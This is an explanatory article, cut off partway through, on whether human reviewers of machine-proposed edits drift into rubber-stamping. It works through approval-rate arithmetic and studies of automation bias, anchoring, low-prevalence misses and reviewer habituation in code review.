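# Does human approval of machine-proposed knowledge edits turn into rubber-stamping?

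## What does it mean for approval to become a rubber stamp?

When humans approve machine-proposed edits, software drafts a change to stored knowledge and a person decides whether it takes effect. This process can update encyclopedias, scientific databases, companies' rule sets and the stored memories of AI systems. The person is there to stop mistakes. The process fails through rubber-stamping when the person keeps approving proposals but the approvals hardly depend on whether the proposals are right.

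Suppose a library catalogue gives a minor novelist's birth year as 1871, and a language model proposes changing it to 1877 based on a newly digitised obituary. The obituary is about another writer of the same name. An editor sees the old and new versions side by side, with a link to the obituary and buttons to approve or reject the change. Because both years are plausible, the editor has almost no chance of noticing the mistake by comparing the versions alone, but a good chance of noticing it after opening the link. If the editor approves the change, the catalogue's log entry is the same whether or not they opened the link.

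A *proposal* is a machine-suggested change to a stored record, rule or memory that takes effect only if a person approves it. The *error rate* is the share of proposals that are wrong before review. The *catch rate* is the share of those wrong proposals that reviewers reject or correct. A *false rejection* is the rejection of a proposal that was right. The *approval rate* is the share of all proposals that reviewers approve. An organisation can read only the approval rate directly from its logs. To measure the others, someone has to find out which proposals were right.

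Counting how often reviewers catch errors takes some care, because many review screens offer more options than approve and reject. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a scheme for work shared between people and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over several steps), lets a reviewer approve a draft, reject it with a reason, edit it, abstain or escalate it. It also records whether an edit kept the agent's decision or replaced it. An editor who tidies the wording of a correct proposal has not caught an error, so counting every edit as a catch will overstate the catch rate.

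On this definition, rubber-stamping depends on outcomes, so even a conscientious person can do it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one step, while someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if a person's required sign-off is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the policy states. In the library, the model would in effect be editing the catalogue under the editor's name.

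Organisations' own reports are limited evidence of whether they review properly. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check automated outputs and only 2% reported no oversight at all. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes employers who use software to score job applicants. Most believed that their managers were making the decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice the tools were. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those red rejections as rubber-stamped. The same person can therefore review some cases carefully and rubber-stamp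 others, and a single catch rate for the whole queue may average over both.

### Approval before publication, correction afterwards

Approval before publication holds a change back until someone decides on it. Correction afterwards lets the change take effect at once and relies on someone to notice a mistake and undo it. On a wiki, undoing another editor's published edit is called a *revert*. Approval delays right proposals along with wrong ones, while correction afterwards exposes readers to an error until somebody finds it. When nobody has reverted an edit, the edit may be right, or nobody may have looked at it.

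*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the British regulator ICO, covers significant automated decisions about people, such as those on loans, jobs and benefits. It treats human involvement as meaningful only if the person comes in before the organisation applies the decision and has the authority to change it. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions get no human involvement. Such rules mostly don't cover edits like a change to a novelist's birth year, and correcting those afterwards can be sensible. But the ICO's test of whether the person could have changed the result is useful for any review queue.

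*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an approval step may only record a click before an action that the click could not alter. For the step to work as a gate, a rejection has to block every route to the change, and a proposal that someone modifies after approval may need approving again. The work reports that its author's own approval queue failed this audit.

An approval step that involves real checking takes a lot of human time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls item-by-item control the strongest and slowest kind, and adds that it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput." It is hard to tell whether that has happened in a given queue from the number most organisations have available.

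### What an approval rate leaves out

Write *e* for the error rate, *f* for the false rejection rate (the share of right proposals that reviewers reject) and *c* for the catch rate. To keep the arithmetic simple, count a correction as a rejection of what the machine proposed. Then

approval rate = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − c)

Here (1 − e)(1 − f) is the share of proposals that are right and approved, and e(1 − c) is the share that are wrong and approved. Suppose three reviewers each get the same 1,000 proposals, of which 30 are wrong.

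| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Approval rate | Errors passed | Right proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 2% | 95.7% | 6 | 19 |
| Hurried | 10% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 27 | 2 |
| Random | 4.3% | 4.3% | 95.7% | 29 | 42 |

The careful reviewer approves, on average, 950.6 of the 970 right proposals and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, for an approval rate of 95.7%. The hurried reviewer approves 99.5% of proposals and lets through more than four times as many errors. On a dashboard, their approval rates differ by less than four percentage points, and a manager who values speed might well prefer the hurried reviewer. The random reviewer reads nothing and rejects about one proposal in 23 by chance, which gives the same approval rate as the careful reviewer but leaves almost every error in the record.

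Rearranging the formula shows why the number is so uninformative:

approval rate = 1 − f − e(c − f)

The catch rate affects the approval rate only after it is multiplied by the error rate. If 3% of proposals are wrong, a reviewer who went from catching no errors to catching all of them would lower the approval rate by three points. A change in the false rejection rate moves the approval rate almost point for point. So when most proposals are right, the approval rate mostly measures how often people reject good ones. The term (c − f) also gives a compact definition of rubber-stamping. If reviewers reject wrong proposals as often as right ones, the catch rate c equals the false rejection rate f, the term is zero, and the decisions carry no information about correctness.

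A high approval rate doesn't prove that review is bad either. If 0.5% of proposals are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error and refuses nothing good will approve 99.5% of them, the same rate as the hurried reviewer, but without passing any errors. Nor does a lower rate prove that review is good, as the random reviewer shows. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly cautions that although correction rates are worth checking, a high one does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, so someone also has to read individual cases.

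### Worse review, better records

The number of errors that enter the catalogue depends on the number of proposals, their error rate, and the share of errors that reviewers miss, so a collapse in the catch rate often does not make the catalogue worse.

Suppose an early model gets 10% of its proposals wrong and editors catch 80% of the errors. Out of 1,000 proposals, 100 are wrong and 20 of those enter the catalogue. A later model gets only 1% wrong, and the editors, who now rarely see a mistake, catch 10% of the errors, so 10 proposals in 1,000 are wrong and 9 enter the catalogue. Review has become nearly useless, catching 1 error instead of 80, but the catalogue takes in fewer than half as many errors as before.

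However, the improvement came from the model. Without review, the later model's 1,000 proposals would have left 10 errors, and the editors caught only one of them. At their old catch rate, 2 errors would have remained.

Processing more proposals can then undo the gain. Better models are useful for proposing more changes, and if the library now processes 10,000 proposals under the same conditions, 90 errors enter the catalogue, compared with 20 from 1,000 proposals in the early days. Above about 2,200 proposals, more errors enter than before. Whether that is a worse result depends on whether the error rate or the number of errors matters more. A reader who looks up a single changed fact is better off, since about 0.9% of changes are now wrong, down from about 2%. The person who has to find and repair the mistakes has more than four times the work. The number of errors also matters more where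 one bad entry can do serious damage, as a wrong dose in a drug database might.

### Three explanations of a rising approval rate

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that approval rates rose among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in public software projects. The overall rate went from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. These rates are low partly because reviewers could also comment without approving or requesting changes. At least three things could explain such a rise, and they call for very different responses.

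**Better proposals** can raise the approval rate without any change in how reviewers judge them. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and wrongly reject 2% of correct proposals, a drop in the error rate from 10% to 1% raises the approval rate from 90.2% to 97.2%, and the errors that get through fall from 20 per thousand proposals to 2. But the approval rate cannot exceed 98% while reviewers still reject 2% of correct proposals, unless they reject incorrect ones even less often. If the rate rises above that limit, the reviewers have changed too.

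**Justified trust** means that reviewers learn from experience where the system is reliable and check less there. They may catch a smaller share of errors, but the time they save outweighs the few extra errors, and they would go back to checking if the system got worse. Something like this may be happening among users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and more experienced users do so more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the figures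 don't show whether users interrupt when the agent makes errors, and experienced users may also be setting harder tasks.

Reviewers can also trust the wrong signal. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study saved effort by reading the applications the tool scored highly, so a good candidate whom it had wrongly marked red would have got only a glance.

The catch rate falls when reviewers lose attention, which has little to do with how good the proposals are. Psychologists distinguish several forms of this problem. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself. *Complacency* is reduced checking of a system that has usually been reliable. *Habituation* is a weakening response to a prompt after seeing it many times. It is familiar in hospital software, where clinicians can *override* (dismiss) an alert that flags a problem with an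 order and continue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly have to approve an AI agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. One countermeasure is *cognitive forcing*, an interface step that makes people think before accepting a suggestion, such as giving their own answer first.

The worry is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge doubted that people could do this. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people can keep watching a mostly unchanging display for only about half an hour, and she argued that operators will not monitor a system effectively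 once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log would not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem was that if the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can follow, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

An editor with a queue of proposals is in a better position than that operator. Each proposal arrives separately, the editor can open the obituary with one click, and a decision about a birth year can wait until tomorrow. Bainbridge remarked that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Her argument probably applies most strongly to knowledge edits when the queue is long enough to put the editor under time pressure again.

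### Evidence that would tell them apart

The approval rate in the logs is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Suppose the careful reviewer above goes from approving 95.7% of proposals to approving 99.5%. The reviewer may now be working like the hurried one, letting through 27 errors per thousand proposals. Or the share of wrong proposals may have dropped to 0.4%, while the reviewer kept catching 80% of them and learned to refuse fewer good ones. In that case, about one error per thousand proposals gets through.

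If reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, they should also approve more changes written by people. Yu and colleagues found that approval of human-written code fell over the same months, while *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up on the same kind of data, found no trend in either direction. Either result counts against general leniency, but neither shows that reviewers kept paying attention to the agents' work or that they stopped, because the agents may have improved while the humans did not. Comparing reviewers who started at different times can help show whether the model or the reviewer changed. An improved model reaches everyone at once, so someone who starts reviewing in July should approve about as readily as a colleague who began in January. If only the colleague's approvals have risen, the reviewer has more likely changed, though possibly by developing well-founded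 trust.

Signs of reviewer effort are hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues also found fewer comments per review, and took this as evidence for habituation over justified trust, because a reviewer with justified trust would approve more but inspect as deeply as before. That seems too strict, since sensible people inspect a reliable source less, and better code leaves less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, and that if it improved, the rising approval would be rational.

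So the quality of the proposals has to be measured separately. A second person can re-read a random sample of all proposals, including approved ones, without knowing what the first reviewer decided. This gives an estimate of the error rate. If that rate has fallen enough to account for the extra approvals, this suggests that the proposals have improved. The catch rate also has to be measured separately, for instance by adding *seeded errors*, proposals known to be wrong, to the queue.

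If the catch rate has fallen, the next step is to find out whether reviewers have justified trust in the proposals or have stopped paying attention. The useful evidence is whether they still respond to differences between proposals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether disagreement with an agent declines over time or as its work becomes more complex. A decline over time is weak evidence of lost attention, since better proposals would produce it too. A decline with complexity is stronger evidence, because harder proposals usually contain more mistakes and an attentive reviewer should object to them more often. A drop in the model's accuracy provides a similar test. If a new version starts confusing writers who share a name, an editor with justified trust will start rejecting birth years again, while an editor who has stopped paying attention will keep approving them at the old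 rate.

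## Why do people accept wrong suggestions, and how often?

In experiments, the share of wrong suggestions that people accept ranges from about one in twelve to about two in three. Some of this variation comes from real differences between reviewers, but much of it comes from how researchers set up the task and what they counted. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people accept bad advice. These usually operate together, so it is often hard to tell which one led someone to accept a particular error.

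### Commission and omission

An *error of commission* is doing the wrong thing because a machine suggested it, as when the library editor approves 1877. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the machine didn't flag a problem. If another novelist's birth year is wrong and the model never proposes a correction, an editor who reviews only the queue will not fix it.

An approval step can stop errors of commission but not errors of omission, because reviewers see only the edits that the machine proposes. The catch rate doesn't count omissions either, so a library that moves its editors from browsing the catalogue to clearing a queue of proposed edits could lose corrections without any change in its review statistics.

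Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in an experiment published in 1999, which much of the later research builds on. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates flew simplified flights on a computer, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressing buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail, but said the gauges and map never did. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

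On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although an instrument on the same screen contradicted each one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives these percentages.

The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Knowing that it made mistakes was evidently not enough to make them check it.

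The aid also helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked, but reduced correct responses by about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If those effects per event stayed constant, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about a fifth of events. This is a rough estimate, since people would probably check more if failures were that common.

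The participants were students doing an unfamiliar task for course credit, but professionals have made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes a simulator test in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Five other indicators of fire were available, and the researchers had reminded the pilots of them beforehand. Afterwards the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

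### Attention drawn away by other tasks

People may accept wrong suggestions because they are busy with other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the existing experiments and concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They argued that automation bias depends partly on the same attentional processes.

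Skitka's students fit this account fairly well, because the joystick task ran continuously and needed most of their attention. But if the aid had freed attention for the joystick, the students who had it should have tracked the target better. They checked the gauges less, yet they tracked the target no better than the students without the aid and rated the session as equally difficult.

An editor who works through the queue between phone calls is in a similar position to those students. An uninterrupted hour would remove the competing task, but not the other reasons for skipping a check.

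### Saving effort

Checking a proposal takes work, and so does rejecting it. In many review queues, approving a proposal takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a reason or finding the right answer. If reviewers try to save effort, they are likely to reject less when rejecting takes more work.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's value chain.) The worker had to mark the value correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the statements themselves to control the errors. A random half of the workers also had to type in the right value whenever they marked one incorrect.

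Workers who had to supply the right value rejected fewer suggestions. They let more errors through but also made fewer false rejections. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%, but there was no difference in models that adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The extra work made people more reluctant to reject suggestions, without clearly making them worse at distinguishing correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Perhaps some workers looked for the right value, found that the suggestion was correct, and changed their minds.

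Beck and colleagues suggest that, when missed errors are the main concern, one group could judge the suggestions and another could correct the ones flagged as wrong. People in the first group would then not save themselves any correction work by approving a suggestion.

Half the workers could win a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus was small and most workers could expect not to get it, so this is weak evidence about incentives in a job. Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, expecting this to shape the workers' view of the AI. It had no noticeable effect on how workers did on the next seven suggestions, which were the ones scored.

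The type of error mattered far more than any of these changes. Workers caught 82% of errors that resembled typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of errors where the AI had taken a real number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when they had to apply the definitions in the instructions to see that a number did not qualify.

Saving effort cannot fully explain that last result, since the definitions appeared on every screen. Some workers probably read them but did not understand how they applied. Many knowledge edits pose the same problem, because more diligence helps only if the reviewer knows enough to recognise the error. An editor who opens the obituary can still approve the wrong year if nothing in it makes clear that it is about another writer.

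These accuracy figures are also less impressive than they seem. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so a worker who rejected all of them without reading would have scored 57%.

### Anchoring on the first answer

*Anchoring* is giving too much weight to the first piece of information one sees. A reviewer who sees "1877" before thinking about the question may start from that year and look for reasons to change it, instead of working out the year from the obituary.

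*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured this among 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with predictions from a working AI system. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

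The researchers then fitted a model of the form

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI prediction

plus a term for differences between the experts. For a given earlier estimate, an AI prediction that was 20 points higher went with a final estimate about 9 points higher. The weight on the AI's prediction was 0.41 when the experts had as long as they liked and 0.48 when they had ten seconds.

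A weight of 0.44 could be rational, because averaging two independent estimates is often better than using either alone. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that a weight of about one half on good independent advice is reasonable. More worryingly, the experts also moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions when those were poor, though by less, so they could tell good predictions from bad ones only to some extent.

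One method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI help, the expert's estimate moved across that threshold to the AI's side, compared with the estimate they had made alone. The AI was right in 29 of those cases and wrong in the other 38, where the expert's own estimate had been right.

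The study's 7% rate of automation bias comes from dividing those 38 cases by all 560 assisted assessments, including the many where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with. The rate must be higher among assessments where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. As a hypothetical example, if the AI were wrong in a quarter of the assessments (140) and the experts had been right on their own in 80% of those (112), the 38 errors would be a rate of 34%.

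The 7% could also be too high because experts who estimate the same image twice sometimes give different answers even without help. The study had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the advice.

There were 19 reversals with the time limit and 19 without it, but time pressure seemed to make them worse. In these cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 points without it, though these are small samples.

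Measured only against the threshold, the experts did slightly worse after seeing the AI's advice, as 38 right judgements became wrong and 29 wrong ones became right. But their estimates became more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Whether the AI helped therefore depends on whether someone needs a good estimate or a correct decision about the sequencing test.

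Reviewers in an approval queue normally see the machine's answer before they form their own. Cognitive forcing can reverse this order.

### Tired reviewers and rare errors

Attention also declines over a long session, though reviewers who make a decision every minute or so may stay more alert than people watching the nearly unchanging displays that Bainbridge wrote about. The workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, but they may have sped up because they had become familiar with the task. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that ten tables may be too few for fatigue to show.

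Even a rested reviewer can miss errors because they are rare. People searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), using a task modelled on the X-ray screening of luggage. People missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% of the images did.

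People accept wrong suggestions partly because they stop searching sooner when there is usually nothing to find. They may also want stronger evidence before saying they have found something, which can be rational.

Imagine that the editor notices a small mismatch, such as a different middle initial in the obituary. Say this happens with 60% of wrong proposals and 5% of right ones. If 30% of all proposals are wrong, the chance that a proposal with a mismatch is wrong is

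(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 84%

so the editor should reject it. If only 1% of proposals are wrong, the same calculation gives 11%. An editor who rejected every mismatch would now mostly be refusing good proposals. The best response is to look at another source, but that takes time, and an editor who has seen many harmless mismatches will be tempted to approve. As the machine improves, the same warning sign becomes weaker evidence of an error.

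The luggage result may not carry over exactly to editing, since a screener looks for a visible object and an editor often has to consult evidence elsewhere. But research on automation points in the same direction. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

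### Physicians and drafted messages

Reviewing text written by a language model resembles approving knowledge edits more than watching gauges does. In a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of these on average, and only one addressed all four.

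Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four AI-drafted messages. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged that draft.

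At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, but only seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. So at least four physicians edited each draft and still left the error in. They may have been polishing the writing, by improving the tone or adding a detail, instead of checking whether the diagnosis was right.

Biro and colleagues suggested that vigilance may have dropped because most of the drafts were fine. That may have contributed, but the session had only 18 messages, and four of the drafts were wrong, so errors were not rare. Anchoring seems at least as likely an explanation in the case of the sick child. To catch that error, a physician had to reread the parent's message and make a diagnosis, when the draft had already supplied a benign one. Also, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the system, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

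All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation cannot show how many would have missed the same problems writing their own replies. Some busy physicians might well have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach virus without a draft. The outdated vaccine advice is also a poor test of attention, since a physician who did not know the new guidance could have read the draft carefully and still approved it.

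### Training and experience

The physicians' results show that professional training does not make people immune to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey had already concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it, though more recent studies suggest that expertise can still reduce it.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To match the cadets, they chose people from the public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, some of it deliberately wrong, from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

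In the easier rounds, where people had enough information to check the algorithm's advice themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. These rates include the rounds where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

The cadets' training includes courses on working with AI, but this comparison can't establish that the training caused the difference between them and the public. The researchers did not assign anyone to the training at random, the academy selects its students, and the cadets took part in 2025 while the public did so in 2022.

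The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds without time pressure or advice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep a first answer when an adviser disagrees, so some of the public's switching may have been sensible. But the gap remained in the adjusted figures, which account for practice scores, and this suggests that skill is not the whole explanation.

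The cadets seemed to pay more attention than the public to how reliable an adviser was likely to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. For the public, the two rates were almost identical. The cadets' behavior resembles the justified trust described earlier.

The pathologists with more years of experience also relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. But those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence is therefore an ambiguous sign, because it may come from knowing the subject or from having seen a machine's answer.

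### Why the rates differ so much

The published rates look as if they measure the same thing, but they don't.

| Task | Own answer before seeing the suggestion? | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a simulated cockpit | No | Wrong instructions followed | 65% |
| Online workers checking emissions figures | No | Wrong figures accepted | 18% to 69%, depending on the type of error |
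| Physicians reviewing drafted messages | No | Faulty drafts with the error left in | 67% on average |
| Pathology experts estimating tumour cells | Yes, two weeks or more before | Right judgements overturned, as a share of all assisted judgements | 7% |
| Cadets and public identifying aircraft | Yes, seconds before | Switches to a wrong answer, as a share of rounds with wrong advice | 8% and 18%, adjusted |

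The two studies with the lowest rates are the ones in which people answered before they saw the advice. Answering first probably protects people, because it makes them do the work at least once and gives them something to compare with the suggestion. But it also changes what researchers can count. In both studies, they record automation bias only when someone abandons a right answer, so they don't count people who were wrong from the start and then received wrong advice that agreed with them. In the physician simulation, an error left in the message counts no matter what the physician would have thought alone.

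The low rates would therefore be lower than the others even if answering first had no effect. Only an experiment that randomly assigns people to answer before or after seeing the same suggestions can separate the benefit of answering first from the effect of how the rates are calculated.

The effort needed to disagree also differs. In the aircraft task, keeping one's own answer took no more effort than changing it, but a physician who rejected a draft had to write a new reply. The errors also varied in how hard they were to find, as the range from 18% to 69% within a single experiment shows. Reviewers will therefore seem more attentive in a study that plants obvious errors than in one that plants subtle ones.

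The physicians and the online workers are the closer comparison for a queue like the library's, because editors see the machine's proposal first, the errors are often plausible, and rejecting a proposal may take more work than approving it. But editors have more time and more sources to consult than the people in these experiments had. A library therefore can't assume its own editors would catch errors at the same rate, though the experiments make a high rate unlikely for errors that take outside knowledge to spot.

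### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust machines too little. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015. According to Beck and colleagues' summary, they found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms humans overall. For example, an editor who once caught the model confusing two novelists may distrust the birth years it suggests for months afterwards.

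Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Kahn and colleagues probably greatly overestimate how often people in their experiment rejected correct advice. They report a rate of about 45% of rounds in both groups, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But they counted someone as following the advice only if the person switched answers. Their percentages also seem to cover nearly every easy round with advice from an algorithm. If 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, with a four in nine chance of algorithmic advice each time, there would be about 524 of these rounds, and the reported total is 516. If so, a cadet who identified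 an aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would count as having rejected good advice.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem, that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the algorithm. The same caution applies to the pathologists, who seldom crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, since an expert with decades of experience may have good reasons to prefer their own reading.

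Better evidence comes from the false rejections in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Only 21% of the workers accepted one correct figure, which looked wrong to anyone who did not know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. The rest were probably confused more than hostile to AI. But attitudes also mattered. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered questions about AI a week before the task, those who were more sceptical of it rejected more suggestions, including more correct ones, but were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors.

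Whether organisations should choose sceptical reviewers depends partly on how many proposals are wrong. Sceptical reviewers did better in a task where most of the scored suggestions were wrong, but they can do worse in a queue where most are right. For example, a sceptical editor might catch 80% of errors and refuse 10% of good proposals, while a trusting one catches 60% and refuses 5%. With Beck and colleagues' mix of suggestions, the sceptic would make the right decision 84% of the time and the trusting editor 75%. If only 3% of proposals were wrong, the sceptic would be right 90% of the time and the trusting editor 94%.

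Out of 1,000 proposals with that lower error rate, the sceptical editor lets through 6 errors and refuses 97 good changes, while the trusting editor lets through 12 and refuses about 49. Many organisations would gladly lose some good changes to keep errors out, but refusing a good correction leaves an old mistake in the record. If all the good proposals here were corrections, the sceptical editor would leave the catalogue with about 103 wrong entries, and the trusting editor with about 61.

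## Does scrutiny fall as the same person approves more?

Most experiments on automation bias last a single session, so they can't show how a reviewer changes over weeks or months. Software development has better records, because its tools can log every decision on two kinds of request. A *pull request* is a proposed set of changes to a program's code, which other developers can review before it joins the main version. A *permission prompt* is a coding agent's request for approval before it takes one action, such as editing a file or running a command.

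Scrutiny can fall as approvals accumulate because an individual reviewer becomes habituated, or because a team is overloaded and work arrives faster than its reviewers can read it. Overloaded reviewers may be as alert as ever, but they have less time for each item or skip some altogether. Halving the queue should help them straight away, while a habituated reviewer might go on approving as before.

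### Seven months of code review

Yu and colleagues examined whether individual reviewers change, using a public collection of pull requests that five coding agents submitted to open-source projects between January and July 2025. Of the 2,494 people who reviewed these pull requests, 400 reviewed at least ten each, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

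In the earliest tenth, reviewers approved 27.9% of the time, and in the latest tenth 42.4%. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

Individual reviewers varied a lot around the average. Between the first and second half of their reviews, 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change. Half of the group had done 17 reviews or fewer, so a single decision could move a person's approval rate by ten points or more. A record that short is weak evidence of whether someone has stopped paying attention.

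Yu and colleagues also looked for signs of how much effort reviewers made. Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues conclude that pull requests were waiting longer and getting less inspection, and that this pattern best fits "reflexive habituation under growing workload".

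The delay includes the time before the reviewer opened the pull request, so it does not measure reading time. If it reflects a growing backlog, as Yu and colleagues suggest, that is a sign of overload. Their explanation therefore combines the two processes, and the data do not show how much each contributed.

The drop in comments is also weaker evidence than it looks. Reviewers often comment to explain an objection, so someone who approves more will tend to write fewer comments even if they read just as carefully. Suppose, as an extreme case, that reviewers commented only when they did not approve. The 1.01 comments per review in the first tenth would then mean 1.40 per review without an approval. At that rate, the last tenth would have had 0.81 comments per review, close to the 0.79 that Yu and colleagues found. In practice, approvals sometimes come with comments, so the rise in approvals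 probably explains only part of the drop, though it could be a large part.

The comments that reviewers still wrote did not get noticeably worse. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* measured about 10,000 of them and found an average length of 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. The variety of their vocabulary, their technical detail and the share that asked a question or suggested a change did not clearly decline either. This counts somewhat against a general loss of attention, although a reviewer who had stopped reading would probably leave no comment.

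Each reviewer's comments changed over time, but the changes differed from person to person. A change in style may simply mean that the reviewer was looking at a different kind of code.

### Could the code have improved?

Neither analysis measured the quality of the code, so the rise in approvals could be a sensible response to better work.

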